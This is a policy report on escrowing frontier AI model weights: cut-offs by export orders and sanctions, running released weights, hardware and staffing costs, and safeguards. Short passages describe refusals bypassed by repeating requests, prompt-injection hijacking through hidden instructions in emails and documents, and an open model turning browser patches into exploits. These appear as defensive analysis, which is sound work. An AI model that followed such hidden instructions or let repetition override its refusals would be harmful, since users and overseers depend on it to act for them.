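| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The developer's 30 days to make a deposit began |
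| 12 June | The order arrived and Anthropic switched both models off | The beneficiary could request a release |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 | The agent was waiting for the developer's reply |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | The agent was still waiting |
| 9 July | | The developer's deadline for the first deposit |
| 10 July | | Earliest release under the Escrow London agreement |
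| 17 July | | Release under the Louisiana form |

When the order arrived, the models were three days old, and the escrow agent might not yet have held any weights. By the earliest date the agent could have released them, Fable 5 had been available again for nine days. A customer could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models on the first evening.

The order didn't forbid American customers to use the models. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. A federal agency with its own running copy and an all-American staff could apparently have kept using the models. Escrow might lawfully have helped such an agency, but only if the escrow agent had released the weights within days.

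### A copy already abroad

If the European government had already been running Mythos 5 in its own data centre, in an installation like the ones at the Pentagon, Anthropic could not have switched it off. The government could have kept using the model, at least for a time, and decided for itself whether to obey the US government.

A European ministry would have needed American permission to receive the weights. Chavez (2026) notes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the United States can revoke an export licence without notice, in whole or in part. The United States also claims authority under its export law over some American technology after it has left the country. The ministry might defy a revocation on its own territory, but it could then lose new models, chips and technical support.

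A private company running the model for the ministry would be more exposed to sanctions. Chavez cites MBaer, a Swiss bank. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut it off from American banks. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss licence and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never made the measure final. A company running an escrowed model might also stop as soon as sanctions were threatened, especially if it had US customers.

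The copy abroad would also have had the old safeguards, with the weakness that led to the order. The US government would have had at least as much reason to worry about that copy as about the one on Anthropic's servers, and no way to ensure that anyone fixed the weakness.

### Who can promise continued access

According to Chavez, American cut-offs rest mainly on two sets of powers. The Treasury can use sanctions to bar American companies from dealing with a named person or organisation. The Commerce Department can use export controls to stop technology from being supplied to particular countries or categories of user, or for particular purposes. Chavez says the June order was the first use of export controls to take a working AI model off the market.

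Sanctions can cut off access indirectly. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected its evidence, after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose the service entirely. An escrow beneficiary in the court's position would have struggled to prove that the vendor had cut it off.

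Chavez concludes that no American provider can guarantee service if the US government orders it to stop, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. Arrangements such as Microsoft's code copies in Switzerland can delay a cut-off or give a customer grounds to challenge it, but only the US government can limit its own power to order one.

Chavez therefore wants the United States to commit to rules for cutting off trusted partners. It would do so only for listed reasons, such as the theft of model weights or the diversion of technology to banned users. Except in an emergency, it would give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it would keep essential services such as health care running. Chavez would write these rules into AI export deals first and into law later, because a new president can cancel an executive promise immediately.

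The European Commission has proposed a cloud law that would generally reserve the most sensitive public systems for providers free of foreign control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said the aim is that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical systems. Europe can pursue this without US cooperation.

Chavez replies that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models, and that replacing them would take years and cost billions. This is a fair criticism of relying on ownership rules alone, but under the alternative, Europe would have to trust a promise from the government that issued the June order. The German Marshall Fund also considers full technological sovereignty unachievable. It expects European states to move national security data to home-grown systems first and to keep American technology for commercial and industrial uses.

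Escrow could be part of either approach, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement between them. Chavez's list of steps to try before a full cut-off includes a supervised handover, which could mean releasing weights to an ally. For that to work, the American government would have to join the agreement and approve the export in advance.

GPS suggests a way to make a commitment not to cut off access last. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without the ability to do so. Weights already running in an allied country would offer similar assurance for one version of a model, because the ally wouldn't depend on Washington's goodwill to keep using it.

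The table sets out the main kinds of cut-off and how far escrow would answer each.

| Cut-off | Example | Would escrow answer it? | What might work better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor fails | Builder.ai, 2025 | Partly, if the licence and release survive bankruptcy law | A standby operator with a current copy |
| The vendor retires a model | Routine replacement of old versions | Yes, if the contract names it as a release condition | A longer notice period |
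| The vendor forbids a particular use | Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | No, because the customer lacks permission rather than a copy | A wider licence or another vendor |
| The vendor stops serving a customer | Google's decision not to continue with Project Maven | Partly, for uses already permitted and if release is immediate | A transition period in the main contract |
| The customer's own government bans the vendor | Federal agencies' loss of Claude, 2026 | No, because the ban would cover the deposited copy | A second vendor |
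| The vendor's government bars foreign users | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Probably not, if the agent still holds the weights | A copy already running abroad, or an open-weight model |
| Domestic users lose access as a side effect of that order | American users of the same models | Possibly, but the usual release takes too long | A copy already running on the customer's machines |
| The vendor's government sanctions one customer | The International Criminal Court's prosecutor | Probably not, because the agent and any operator would fear sanctions too | A provider with no American owner or suppliers |

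## Running released weights without the vendor's software and hardware

A government that has secured the release of a model's weights and holds a licence to run the model still has to turn the weights into a working service. No developer of a closed frontier model appears to have published an account of a customer doing this without its help, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models. When a company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI publishes a model's weights, it generally does not release the complete system it uses to serve its own customers. Outsiders have to run the model with other software, often on other chips, and several have described what went wrong.

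### From the file to the first answer

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as 96 files totalling 1.56 terabytes. If a closed model of that size were in escrow, the government would first decrypt the files and check them for damage. It would then copy them to the machines that will run the model, which would take about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. These steps are easier than the rest, provided that someone tested the decryption key before the crisis.

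The weight files hold labelled grids of numbers, and separate architecture code determines how the computer combines them. Before the release, the cloud company Northflank noted that hosting Kimi K3 would require serving software that supported its new design.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, already contain code for common model architectures. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that most of SGLang worked unchanged for the earlier Kimi K2.5, because that model resembled ones SGLang already served. Kimi K3 needed more changes. It has 896 specialised subnetworks, called experts, in most of its layers and uses 16 of them for each token (a short piece of text). In 69 of its 93 attention layers, it keeps a fixed block of memory that it overwrites with every token. None of SGLang's existing code for experts worked without changes,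 and its developers also had to rebuild the way it stores and reuses earlier text. A closed model could have equally unusual parts, and a beneficiary would know about them only from the deposit.

The tokenizer must match the weights exactly. With the wrong one, the model would load normally but produce nonsense, because each token number would stand for the wrong piece of text.

Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory, so a model can run on fewer chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of 16 Nvidia H200 or H20 chips for that trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version at 4 bits, Moonshot AI gives 8 H200s. But a chip may not be able to calculate in the developer's chosen format. Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit format that Nvidia's newest chips handle directly, while the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200, has to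 convert the weights as it runs.

A user reported on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 that the model wrote 16.8 tokens a second for one person on 16 H200s, and blamed the conversion for the low speed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens a second on 16 newer GB300 chips.

The software also has to split the model across chips. It can cut each grid into slices, put different experts on different chips, or give each chip a few complete layers. The slices must be equal in size. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) found that 32 was the only workable number of chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, because the number had to divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads and its layer width of 7,168.

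Software that splits a model poorly across chips can use up all their memory. The H200 user first tried a special version of vLLM, which put 130 GB of weights on each chip instead of the 98 GB expected from an even split. Doubling the number of chips reduced this only to 127 GB, apparently because the software was copying a large part of the model to every chip. SGLang used 103 GB per chip with the same files and took 13 minutes to start.

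Once the model is running, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. It also handles many users' requests together, which is called batching. This increases total output because reading the weights from memory takes most of the time, and the chips can use each weight for many requests once they have read it. On the H200s, 54 simultaneous requests produced a total of 147 tokens a second, almost nine times as many as one request did, but each user got fewer than three tokens a second.

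The software must then put the user's question into the prompt format the model learned in training, with markers showing who is speaking. Most developers supply a text template for this, but Moonshot supplies a Python program for Kimi K3. To search a database, the model outputs a request in a set format, and a parser has to recognise the request, pass it to the database and return the result.

### How much memory a service needs

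A rough formula for the memory is:

**memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (working memory per token × tokens in use)**

The parameters here are the model's weights, and the tokens in use are the tokens in all conversations running at once. Kimi K3 also needs a fixed amount of memory for each conversation, because of the layers that overwrite their memory.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes because they also include scaling factors and store some parts of the model in a more precise format.

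If a machine has eight of Nvidia's B300 chips with 270 GB of usable memory each, and the software can fill 85 percent of that memory, the setting in the H200 report, each chip has room for about 230 GB. An eighth of the weights takes 195 GB, which leaves 35 GB for conversations. LMSYS puts the working memory on each chip at about 27 kilobytes per token. The fixed block is about 54 megabytes, and SGLang reserves at least four such blocks for each running request.

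| Tokens in each conversation | Working memory per conversation, on each chip | Conversations the machine can run at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 0.43 GB | 81 |
| 20,000 | 0.76 GB | 46 |
| 200,000 | 5.6 GB | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.2 GB | 1 |

If a tenth of a ministry's 5,000 staff have a request running at the busiest moment, each with a long report of 20,000 tokens, the ministry needs memory for 500 conversations. At 46 conversations per machine, that takes 11 machines, or 88 chips. The machines would hold 11 copies of the weights, about 17 terabytes in all.

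Better software would cut the number of chips needed by more than half. When the model is split across eight chips in the usual way, each chip keeps a full copy of the per-token memory. LMSYS divides that memory among the chips instead, which makes room for almost eight times as many tokens. One machine could then run 123 of the ministry's conversations, and five machines (40 chips) would be enough. Moonshot's advice to use at least 64 chips falls between the totals with and without this feature.

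Memory sets only the minimum number of chips. To give each of the 500 users 20 tokens a second, the ministry would need 10,000 tokens a second. At the speed of the H200 user's almost untuned system, that would take about 1,100 chips, though that system's output was still rising when the test ended. LMSYS reports up to 2,633 tokens a second per chip for a carefully tuned system. At that speed, memory would determine how many chips the ministry needed. The ministry would also want spare machines in case some failed.

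A government can't do this calculation for the leading closed models, because their developers don't disclose the number of parameters. A model with twice as many parameters as Kimi K3, stored in the same format, would take up 3.1 terabytes for its weights alone and wouldn't fit on the eight-chip machine. The government needs the developer's hardware specification before it signs the escrow agreement, so that it has time to budget for the machines.

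### Rebuilding a developer's serving system

DeepSeek's *Day 6* describes in unusual detail how a developer serves its own models. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 227 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or roughly 1,800 chips. Groups of four machines processed users' input, and separate groups of 18 generated the answers.

The writing groups were large because each layer of the models has 256 experts but uses only eight for any token, so a small number of users would leave most experts mostly idle. DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 chips and served many users at once. It made extra copies of the most heavily used experts and split the work into two halves, so that the chips could process one half while data for the other moved between machines. Each machine could read about 73,700 tokens a second, including text it had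 already processed and saved, or write about 14,800.

DeepSeek didn't publish this whole system, but that week it released several of the main parts, including the software that moves data between experts and the program that balances their work (DeepSeek, 2025). The SGLang team used these parts to build its own version, which it described on 5 May in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), about nine weeks after DeepSeek's account and just over four months after DeepSeek released V3's weights.

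On 96 H100 chips in 12 machines, the SGLang version processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second per machine. The output figure isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 14,800, because the SGLang test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's real conversations averaged about 5,000. In a closer comparison with DeepSeek's own test data, the SGLang version was 20 percent slower at processing input and 6.6 percent slower at generating output, though the output test had to simulate one of DeepSeek's techniques. Users would have waited two to five seconds for an answer to begin, which a ministry could probably tolerate.

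The new system generated up to five times as many tokens as a simpler setup on the same hardware. A government with DeepSeek's weights in early 2025 could have run them with ordinary open-source software, but it might have needed about five times as many chips to serve the same number of people.

The team also had a lot of outside help. DeepSeek had published the hardest parts, a cloud company provided the 96 chips, and engineers from Nvidia and LinkedIn worked on the code. The beneficiary of a confidential deposit couldn't easily get as much help, because it couldn't give outsiders the weights and might not even be free to describe a fault on a public forum, as the H200 user did.

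Later models took less time to get running. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2 on 128 H200 GPUs that July, the month Moonshot released it. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, SGLang supported it the same day, although the largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters and a new way of compressing its memory of earlier text.

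*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how well V4 ran in the weeks after its release. SGLang and vLLM both worked well on Nvidia chips from the start, but developers still put thousands of hours into improving the software. On Nvidia's B200, the output for a given amount of electricity rose by about two-thirds in six weeks without hardware changes.

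Kimi K3 also ran on vLLM and SGLang on its first day, but their developers had started work before then. vLLM's developers had described their work on the model a week earlier, and Moonshot contributed part of the code, according to GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips. SGLang's developers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia. Their first version generated 44 tokens per second for a single user, and 15 rounds of changes raised this to 113.

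Same-day support mostly shows what outsiders can do when the developer helps them in advance. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) thanks DeepSeek for this kind of help. Open-weight developers have a reason to provide it because they want other companies to run their models well. A developer in a dispute with a government would not have that reason, and a bankrupt one might have no staff left to help. The escrow agreement would therefore have to let a standby operator run the model before any crisis, as ICANN's operators practise with registry data.

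### Checking that the answers are right

A model can run at full speed and still give bad answers. Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, contained code that worked only for models with layers 4,096 numbers wide, while the largest version of DeepSeek V4 has a width of 7,168. At first the program stopped with an error message. Nvidia's engineers then removed the check that triggered it but didn't fix the code. Shan and colleagues found that, for more than a week, the model ran on the default settings without crashing but produced corrupted text.

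Tool calling can fail just as silently. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all correctly formatted. The engineer's first run on vLLM made only 218 correctly formatted calls.

The weights were fine, but the engineer found three faults in the surrounding software:

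- vLLM discarded a setting that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the user's text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data format, and the template then printed pieces of computer code in the prompt.
- The parser rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the standard form.

Moonshot's engineers helped fix the first two problems and explained that their own service avoids the third by correcting the labels in earlier messages before passing them to the model. An outsider might not have discovered that step even after months of studying the weights.

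After the repairs, valid calls rose to about 1,000, but roughly 300 calls were still faulty. In many of these, the model called a tool that wasn't listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM didn't have. A beneficiary would therefore need the small programs that run before and after the model, and a developer could easily forget to list them in the deposit.

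Moonshot AI writes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it began investigating after users reported odd test scores for its Kimi models. Many of them had chosen the wrong settings, but when Moonshot tested other companies' services, it also found "widespread" differences from its own.

Moonshot responded by publishing a set of tests for hosts, which check settings, image reading and tool calls. The tests include difficult mathematics problems that make the model write very long answers, because some memory and number-format faults don't show up in short ones. A final test, which Moonshot hasn't published, gives the model real programming tasks. The whole process takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip machines.

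Some hosts do pass Moonshot AI's tests. In a November 2025 test listed in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the American host Fireworks made 1,703 tool calls and Moonshot's own service made 1,958, all of them valid. An experienced company can thus serve another company's model reliably, at least by this measure, although Fireworks' copy used tools less often.

Hosts can always compare their results with those from Moonshot's own service. A government that had lost access to a closed model couldn't do that, so it would have to collect answers from the developer's service beforehand, for every version it might need to run. It should include its own documents and tools in the test, because a general set of questions might miss a fault in the database it relies on.

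Even developers make these mistakes with their own models. In September 2025, Anthropic explained why some of Claude's answers had got worse over the previous weeks. Anthropic was serving Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three faults it found:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
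- An incorrect setting on the TPU servers corrupted some of the text that three models produced, for between four and nine days.
- A hidden fault in the compiler for the TPUs interfered with the choice of the next token. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, according to Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025). The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could examine. A ministry handling secret material would probably have stricter rules and fewer engineers.

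In April 2026 Anthropic reported another decline in quality, this time in its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to a lower default setting for how long the model thinks, a fault that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and new standing instructions. An instruction to keep answers short lowered the results on one test by 3 percent. None of these causes involved the weights, so a government with exactly the right weights in escrow could still have had the same problems.

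Customers kept using Claude throughout both episodes. An imperfect copy may be good enough in a crisis, depending on the work. A ministry could accept a slightly worse summary of a long report, but a hospital checking drug doses would need to know how often the copy differed from the version it had approved.

### Weights prepared for different chips

Weights aren't tied to one make of chip, but the software used to run them is. If a developer had prepared its deposit for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium and the government owned Nvidia chips, the government would have to convert the weights into a format its chips could use and split them differently across those chips. It would also have to replace the kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation quickly on a chip, and then test the model again.

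Some of the code might carry over. According to notes by Lockwood, Anthropic appears to use JAX, a programming framework that works on Nvidia's chips as well as Google's TPUs. Code hand-tuned for TPUs would still need replacing. But moving to Nvidia's chips would have avoided the compiler fault that affected Claude Haiku.

DeepSeek V4 is a good public test of how long such work takes. At its release, AMD's MI355X chips could run the model but couldn't use its 4-bit weights. Each user got one or two tokens a second, which Shan and colleagues considered unusable. AMD's engineers replaced the slow, general-purpose code with kernels written for the MI355X, and by day 26 they had increased the output more than a hundredfold. They were working on their own company's chip and a public model, with two established open-source programs. A ministry's contractors might take longer, although they could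 start from the developer's working code.

Chips work much better when a model's developer plans for them. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei demonstrated the model running on them at its release.

A government should therefore ask which chips the developer already supports. If the developer serves the model on Nvidia's chips as well as its main chips, as Anthropic did in 2025, the deposit can include the Nvidia version at little extra cost. Otherwise, the government would probably have to pay for one to be developed. It could also rent Google's or Amazon's chips, but both companies mainly offer them through their own American-run clouds, which would not protect the government from an American order.

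### Where the chips would come from in a crisis

The number of chips a government needs depends heavily on their type. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports on running DeepSeek-R1 on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, while LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports results from a much newer chip. The table compares their results with those of the two systems described earlier. Its last column estimates how many chips of each type would have been needed to generate the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's users received in a day, assuming steady demand. These estimates are rough because they exclude the additional chips needed to process the input, and because the tests used inputs of different lengths.

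| Nvidia chip | Tokens written per second, per chip | Chips needed for DeepSeek's daily output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | About 710 | 2,700 |
| H800, in DeepSeek's own service | 1,850 | 1,050 |
| H100 | 2,785 | 700 |
| GB200 | 13,386 | 145 |

Old or weak chips can keep a service going if there are enough of them, but a government that hadn't bought any before a cut-off would probably have to wait for them. In April 2026, Anthropic called computing power "a constraint across the entire industry", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). If one of the largest buyers couldn't get all it wanted, a government buying at short notice would probably struggle too.

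A government's chances of finding hardware to run the released weights would depend on why it had lost access to the model. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the machines that served its customers might be idle, and the government could try to rent them with the right software already installed. If a foreign government had blocked access, the developer would still be using its machines for other customers. Everyone who had lost the model would be looking for spare chips at the same time, perhaps to run an open-weight substitute. An order against the government itself might also prevent American cloud companies from renting to it, though chips it already owned would keep working.

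The quickest way to get hardware may be to reassign machines the state already uses for other work. DeepSeek does this every day, moving machines from research to customer service in the daytime and back at night. A government with a national supercomputer could do the same if it had decided beforehand whose work would stop. It would also need to check that the supercomputer had enough memory, and a fast enough network between its chips, to run the model.

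Renting is cheap in normal times. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, but this was a "spot" price, discounted because the cloud company can take the capacity back at short notice. A government would need a firm reservation. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, reserving the 88 chips in the ministry example would cost about $3.9 million a year. The chips would draw roughly 190 kilowatts, based on Shan and colleagues' figure of 2.17 kilowatts per B200, which includes the data centre's overheads.

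That is a modest sum for a government. The ministry could use the chips every day to run an open-weight model, which would give its staff regular practice, and switch to the escrowed model if it lost its usual service.

### How much common software and AI agents could help

One could argue that most of the difficulties described here are getting smaller. Open-weight models come in documented file formats, and vLLM and SGLang run most of these models. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 running on H100s, an older chip, the day after the model's release, with images, tools and very long conversations all working. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the DeepSeek V4 measurements, tests models on chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and OpenAI, and publishes the instructions it used for every result. An engineer whose chips differ from the vendor's can therefore often start from a working example.

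AI coding agents could shorten the work further by writing kernels, converting files and trying hundreds of settings overnight. They can also find faults that people miss. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the relevant code, the model found the fault that had made Claude Code keep deleting earlier reasoning. That fault had got past human and automated reviewers, and the previous version, Opus 4.6, did not find it. A job similar to the one that took the SGLang team nine weeks in 2025 would probably take less time now.

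A cut-off might take away the government's best coding agent, but the government could use another developer's model or an open-weight one instead. Once the escrowed model was running, even at a few tokens a second, it could help improve its own serving software.

These are good reasons to expect a first answer quickly. A complete deposit would help even more, because the beneficiary could start with the developer's own serving stack. With matching chips ready, copying and loading a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about half an hour. If the tests took as long as Moonshot's and nothing went wrong, the government could have a tested service in about 16 hours.

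If the government had only the weights and a different make of chip, weeks would be a safer estimate, even with capable agents. An agent can't look up an undocumented step such as Moonshot's relabelling of old tool calls. It might work the step out by comparing the copy's answers with the developer's, but only if the government had saved the developer's answers before losing the service.

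## Safeguards, updates, staff and the ageing of a deposited model

A released model that has passed its tests is roughly as good as the developer's service was on the day of the cut-off. After that, the developer keeps correcting faults, blocking new kinds of misuse and replacing the model every few months. The government's copy gets fixes and new safeguards only if the government makes them, and the government can't train the next model.

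### Protections inside and outside the weights

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, so this protection is part of the weights and comes with every copy. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls it a model-level safeguard. System-level safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as classifiers that check each request and block dangerous ones. A developer can switch these off without changing the weights. To measure the full ability of three closed American models, CAISI tested versions with system-level safeguards off but model-level safeguards still in place.

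*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users work only for whoever controls access to the model. A government that kept a copy released from escrow on its own servers would have that control, and could use these protections if the deposit included them.

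A deposited model would need safeguards beyond its training, because training a model to refuse isn't enough. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks from known software flaws. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

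System-level safeguards need constant revision because people keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests. A classifier learns from examples and may not recognise an attempt unlike any of them. The developer then has to collect new examples, retrain the classifier and check how much harmless work it now blocks, as Anthropic did before it brought back Fable 5. Developers learn of new methods from a huge number of conversations and from outside researchers, while a government would see only what its own staff typed.

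For a ministry whose users are all known employees, hijacking may be a more serious risk than deliberate misuse. In hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads during its work, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The ministry might even want looser misuse filters for its security staff, who need to study attacks to stop them.

CAISI tested whether attacks could hijack models in a simulated office with emails, calendars and files. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept searching for attacks suited to each model. With that system, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the closed American models.

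If nobody updates a model, its weaknesses remain for attackers to find. Attackers may have practised on the same version while it was publicly available, and if the developer later finds a weakness, it will fix only its own service. The government could fine-tune its copy, but it would then have to test the whole model again. It would do better to limit what the model may do. For example, requiring a person to approve every outgoing email works even against attacks nobody has seen before.

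### Security patches

The model also depends on ordinary software, including an operating system, chip drivers and the serving program. An agent that can search the web or run code also needs a browser, a programming language and often dozens of smaller packages. If the developer deposited its serving stack every quarter, the copy could be 13 weeks old at the cut-off. An uncontested release under the Louisiana form or the Escrow London agreement takes another four or five weeks, so the software could be missing four months of security fixes on its first day of use.

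At the current rate of discovery, many software flaws can come to light in four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in July that disclosures of software flaws had jumped after the arrival of Claude Mythos, a sign that AI was finding them at scale. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical flaws that people called "Black October", including one in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

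Publishing a fix is itself risky, because anyone who compares the old and new code can see what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a free model, GLM-5.3, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A ministry that waited for a monthly maintenance day to install its patches would now be taking a much bigger risk than it was a few years ago.

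The ministry wouldn't have to treat every flaw as an emergency. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck cited by Clubic. The ministry could start with the programs that handle web pages and files from outside. A copy on an air-gapped network, like the one at Los Alamos, is harder for attackers to reach, but its agents can't search the web and someone has to carry patches in.

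Each patch can also change the model's answers, as the faults in vLLM's handling of Kimi K2 suggest, so the ministry should test the model again before using a patch. Moonshot's tests take 15 hours on two eight-chip machines. Running them every week would cost about $62,000 a year at $5 per chip per hour, which is affordable. The delay is harder to accept, because the ministry would have to either run the service with a known flaw during the tests or install an urgent patch untested.

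Public patches cover only public software. If the developer had adapted an open-source program, the official patch might not fit, and an engineer would have to rewrite it. Nobody would publish patches for the developer's own code, so the ministry would have to look for flaws in it with its own tools. Attackers would find the search harder too, since they wouldn't have the source code.

### The people a service needs

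CAISI has shown that a government team can do part of this work. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers with three types of Nvidia chip, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out mistakes in its setup. Z.ai's documentation helped. For example, scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. But CAISI needed the model only for tests, whereas a ministry's service would have to run continuously.

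Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about six employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works perhaps 1,600 of them after holidays, illness and training. The table uses that figure for the two jobs that can't wait until morning. It is a rough estimate based on shift patterns, not on any developer's staffing records, and it assumes that the data centre's owner maintains the machines.

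| Role | Main work | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference engineers | Keep the serving stack running, install patches and recover from crashes | 6 |
| Security staff | Watch for intruders and keep track of newly published flaws | 6 |
| Evaluators | Test the service after each change and compare it with the developer's saved answers | 3 |
| Safeguard engineers | Retrain classifiers and review what they block | 3 |
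| People who know the model | Explain known faults and how the developer worked around them | 2 |

At an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, these 20 people would cost $5 million a year. That is more than the $3.9 million estimated earlier for the ministry's 88 chips. A country could share the cost by having one standby operator serve every ministry. It could also save money by having engineers on call at home overnight, if it could accept slower repairs.

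The last row of the table is the hardest to fill because engineers don't write down everything they know about a model. Someone at the developer knows which kinds of question make the model repeat itself, or which setting the team changed after a week of problems. Moonshot's own staff had to tell outsiders that the company relabels old tool calls.

### Hiring the developer's engineers

After a bankruptcy, the government could try to hire the developer's engineers. NCC Group found that customers of ordinary software often do this. But a ministry bound by civil service pay scales would probably lose most of a frontier developer's engineers to rival AI companies. It might do better to offer a few of them well-paid six-month contracts.

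If the developer is solvent and has fallen out with the government, its engineers still work there. Some might quit because they sympathize with the government's case, but they would still owe the developer confidentiality and could be sued for helping to run its model. If a foreign government ordered the cut-off, an engineer from that country might also break the law by helping.

The escrow agreement could deal with some of this in advance by releasing named engineers from their confidentiality duties for work on the deposited model and allowing the government to pay them a yearly fee to be available. But courts in Britain and the United States will rarely order a person to do a job, so an engineer who changed their mind would at most owe money. A foreign government's order could also override the contract.

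Training the government's own people is safer. Two or three engineers from the standby operator could spend a few weeks each year with the developer's team and get the current version running themselves under the team's supervision. Between visits, they could stay in practice by running the ministry's open-weight model. The developer would have to let outsiders learn how it serves its models, knowledge it may regard as nearly as valuable as the weights.

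### What AI agents could take over

AI agents could do part of the team's work, especially tasks whose success can be tested. An agent can read every new security notice, identify those that affect the service, prepare the patches and run the tests overnight. It can also sort the requests that the classifiers block, so a person need review only the doubtful ones.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 as an agent to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders do. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster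 than a hospital can change its defences.

Broader tests suggest caution about replacing whole jobs with AI. Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate its work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks involved research and publishing, so the result may not apply to running servers.

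If agents watched the service at night and woke an engineer only when necessary, each round-the-clock role might need three people instead of six. The team would shrink from 20 to 14 and cost $3.5 million a year. People would still have to decide whether a small change in the model's answers matters to a hospital, and take responsibility for mistakes. They should also approve any change to the serving stack, because an agent that reads outside reports could be hijacked.

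### How fast a deposited model falls behind

Good maintenance can keep a model safe and running, but it does little to close the gap with newer ones. Epoch AI measures that gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a model three months old is typically 3.5 points behind the newest. Epoch AI also found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

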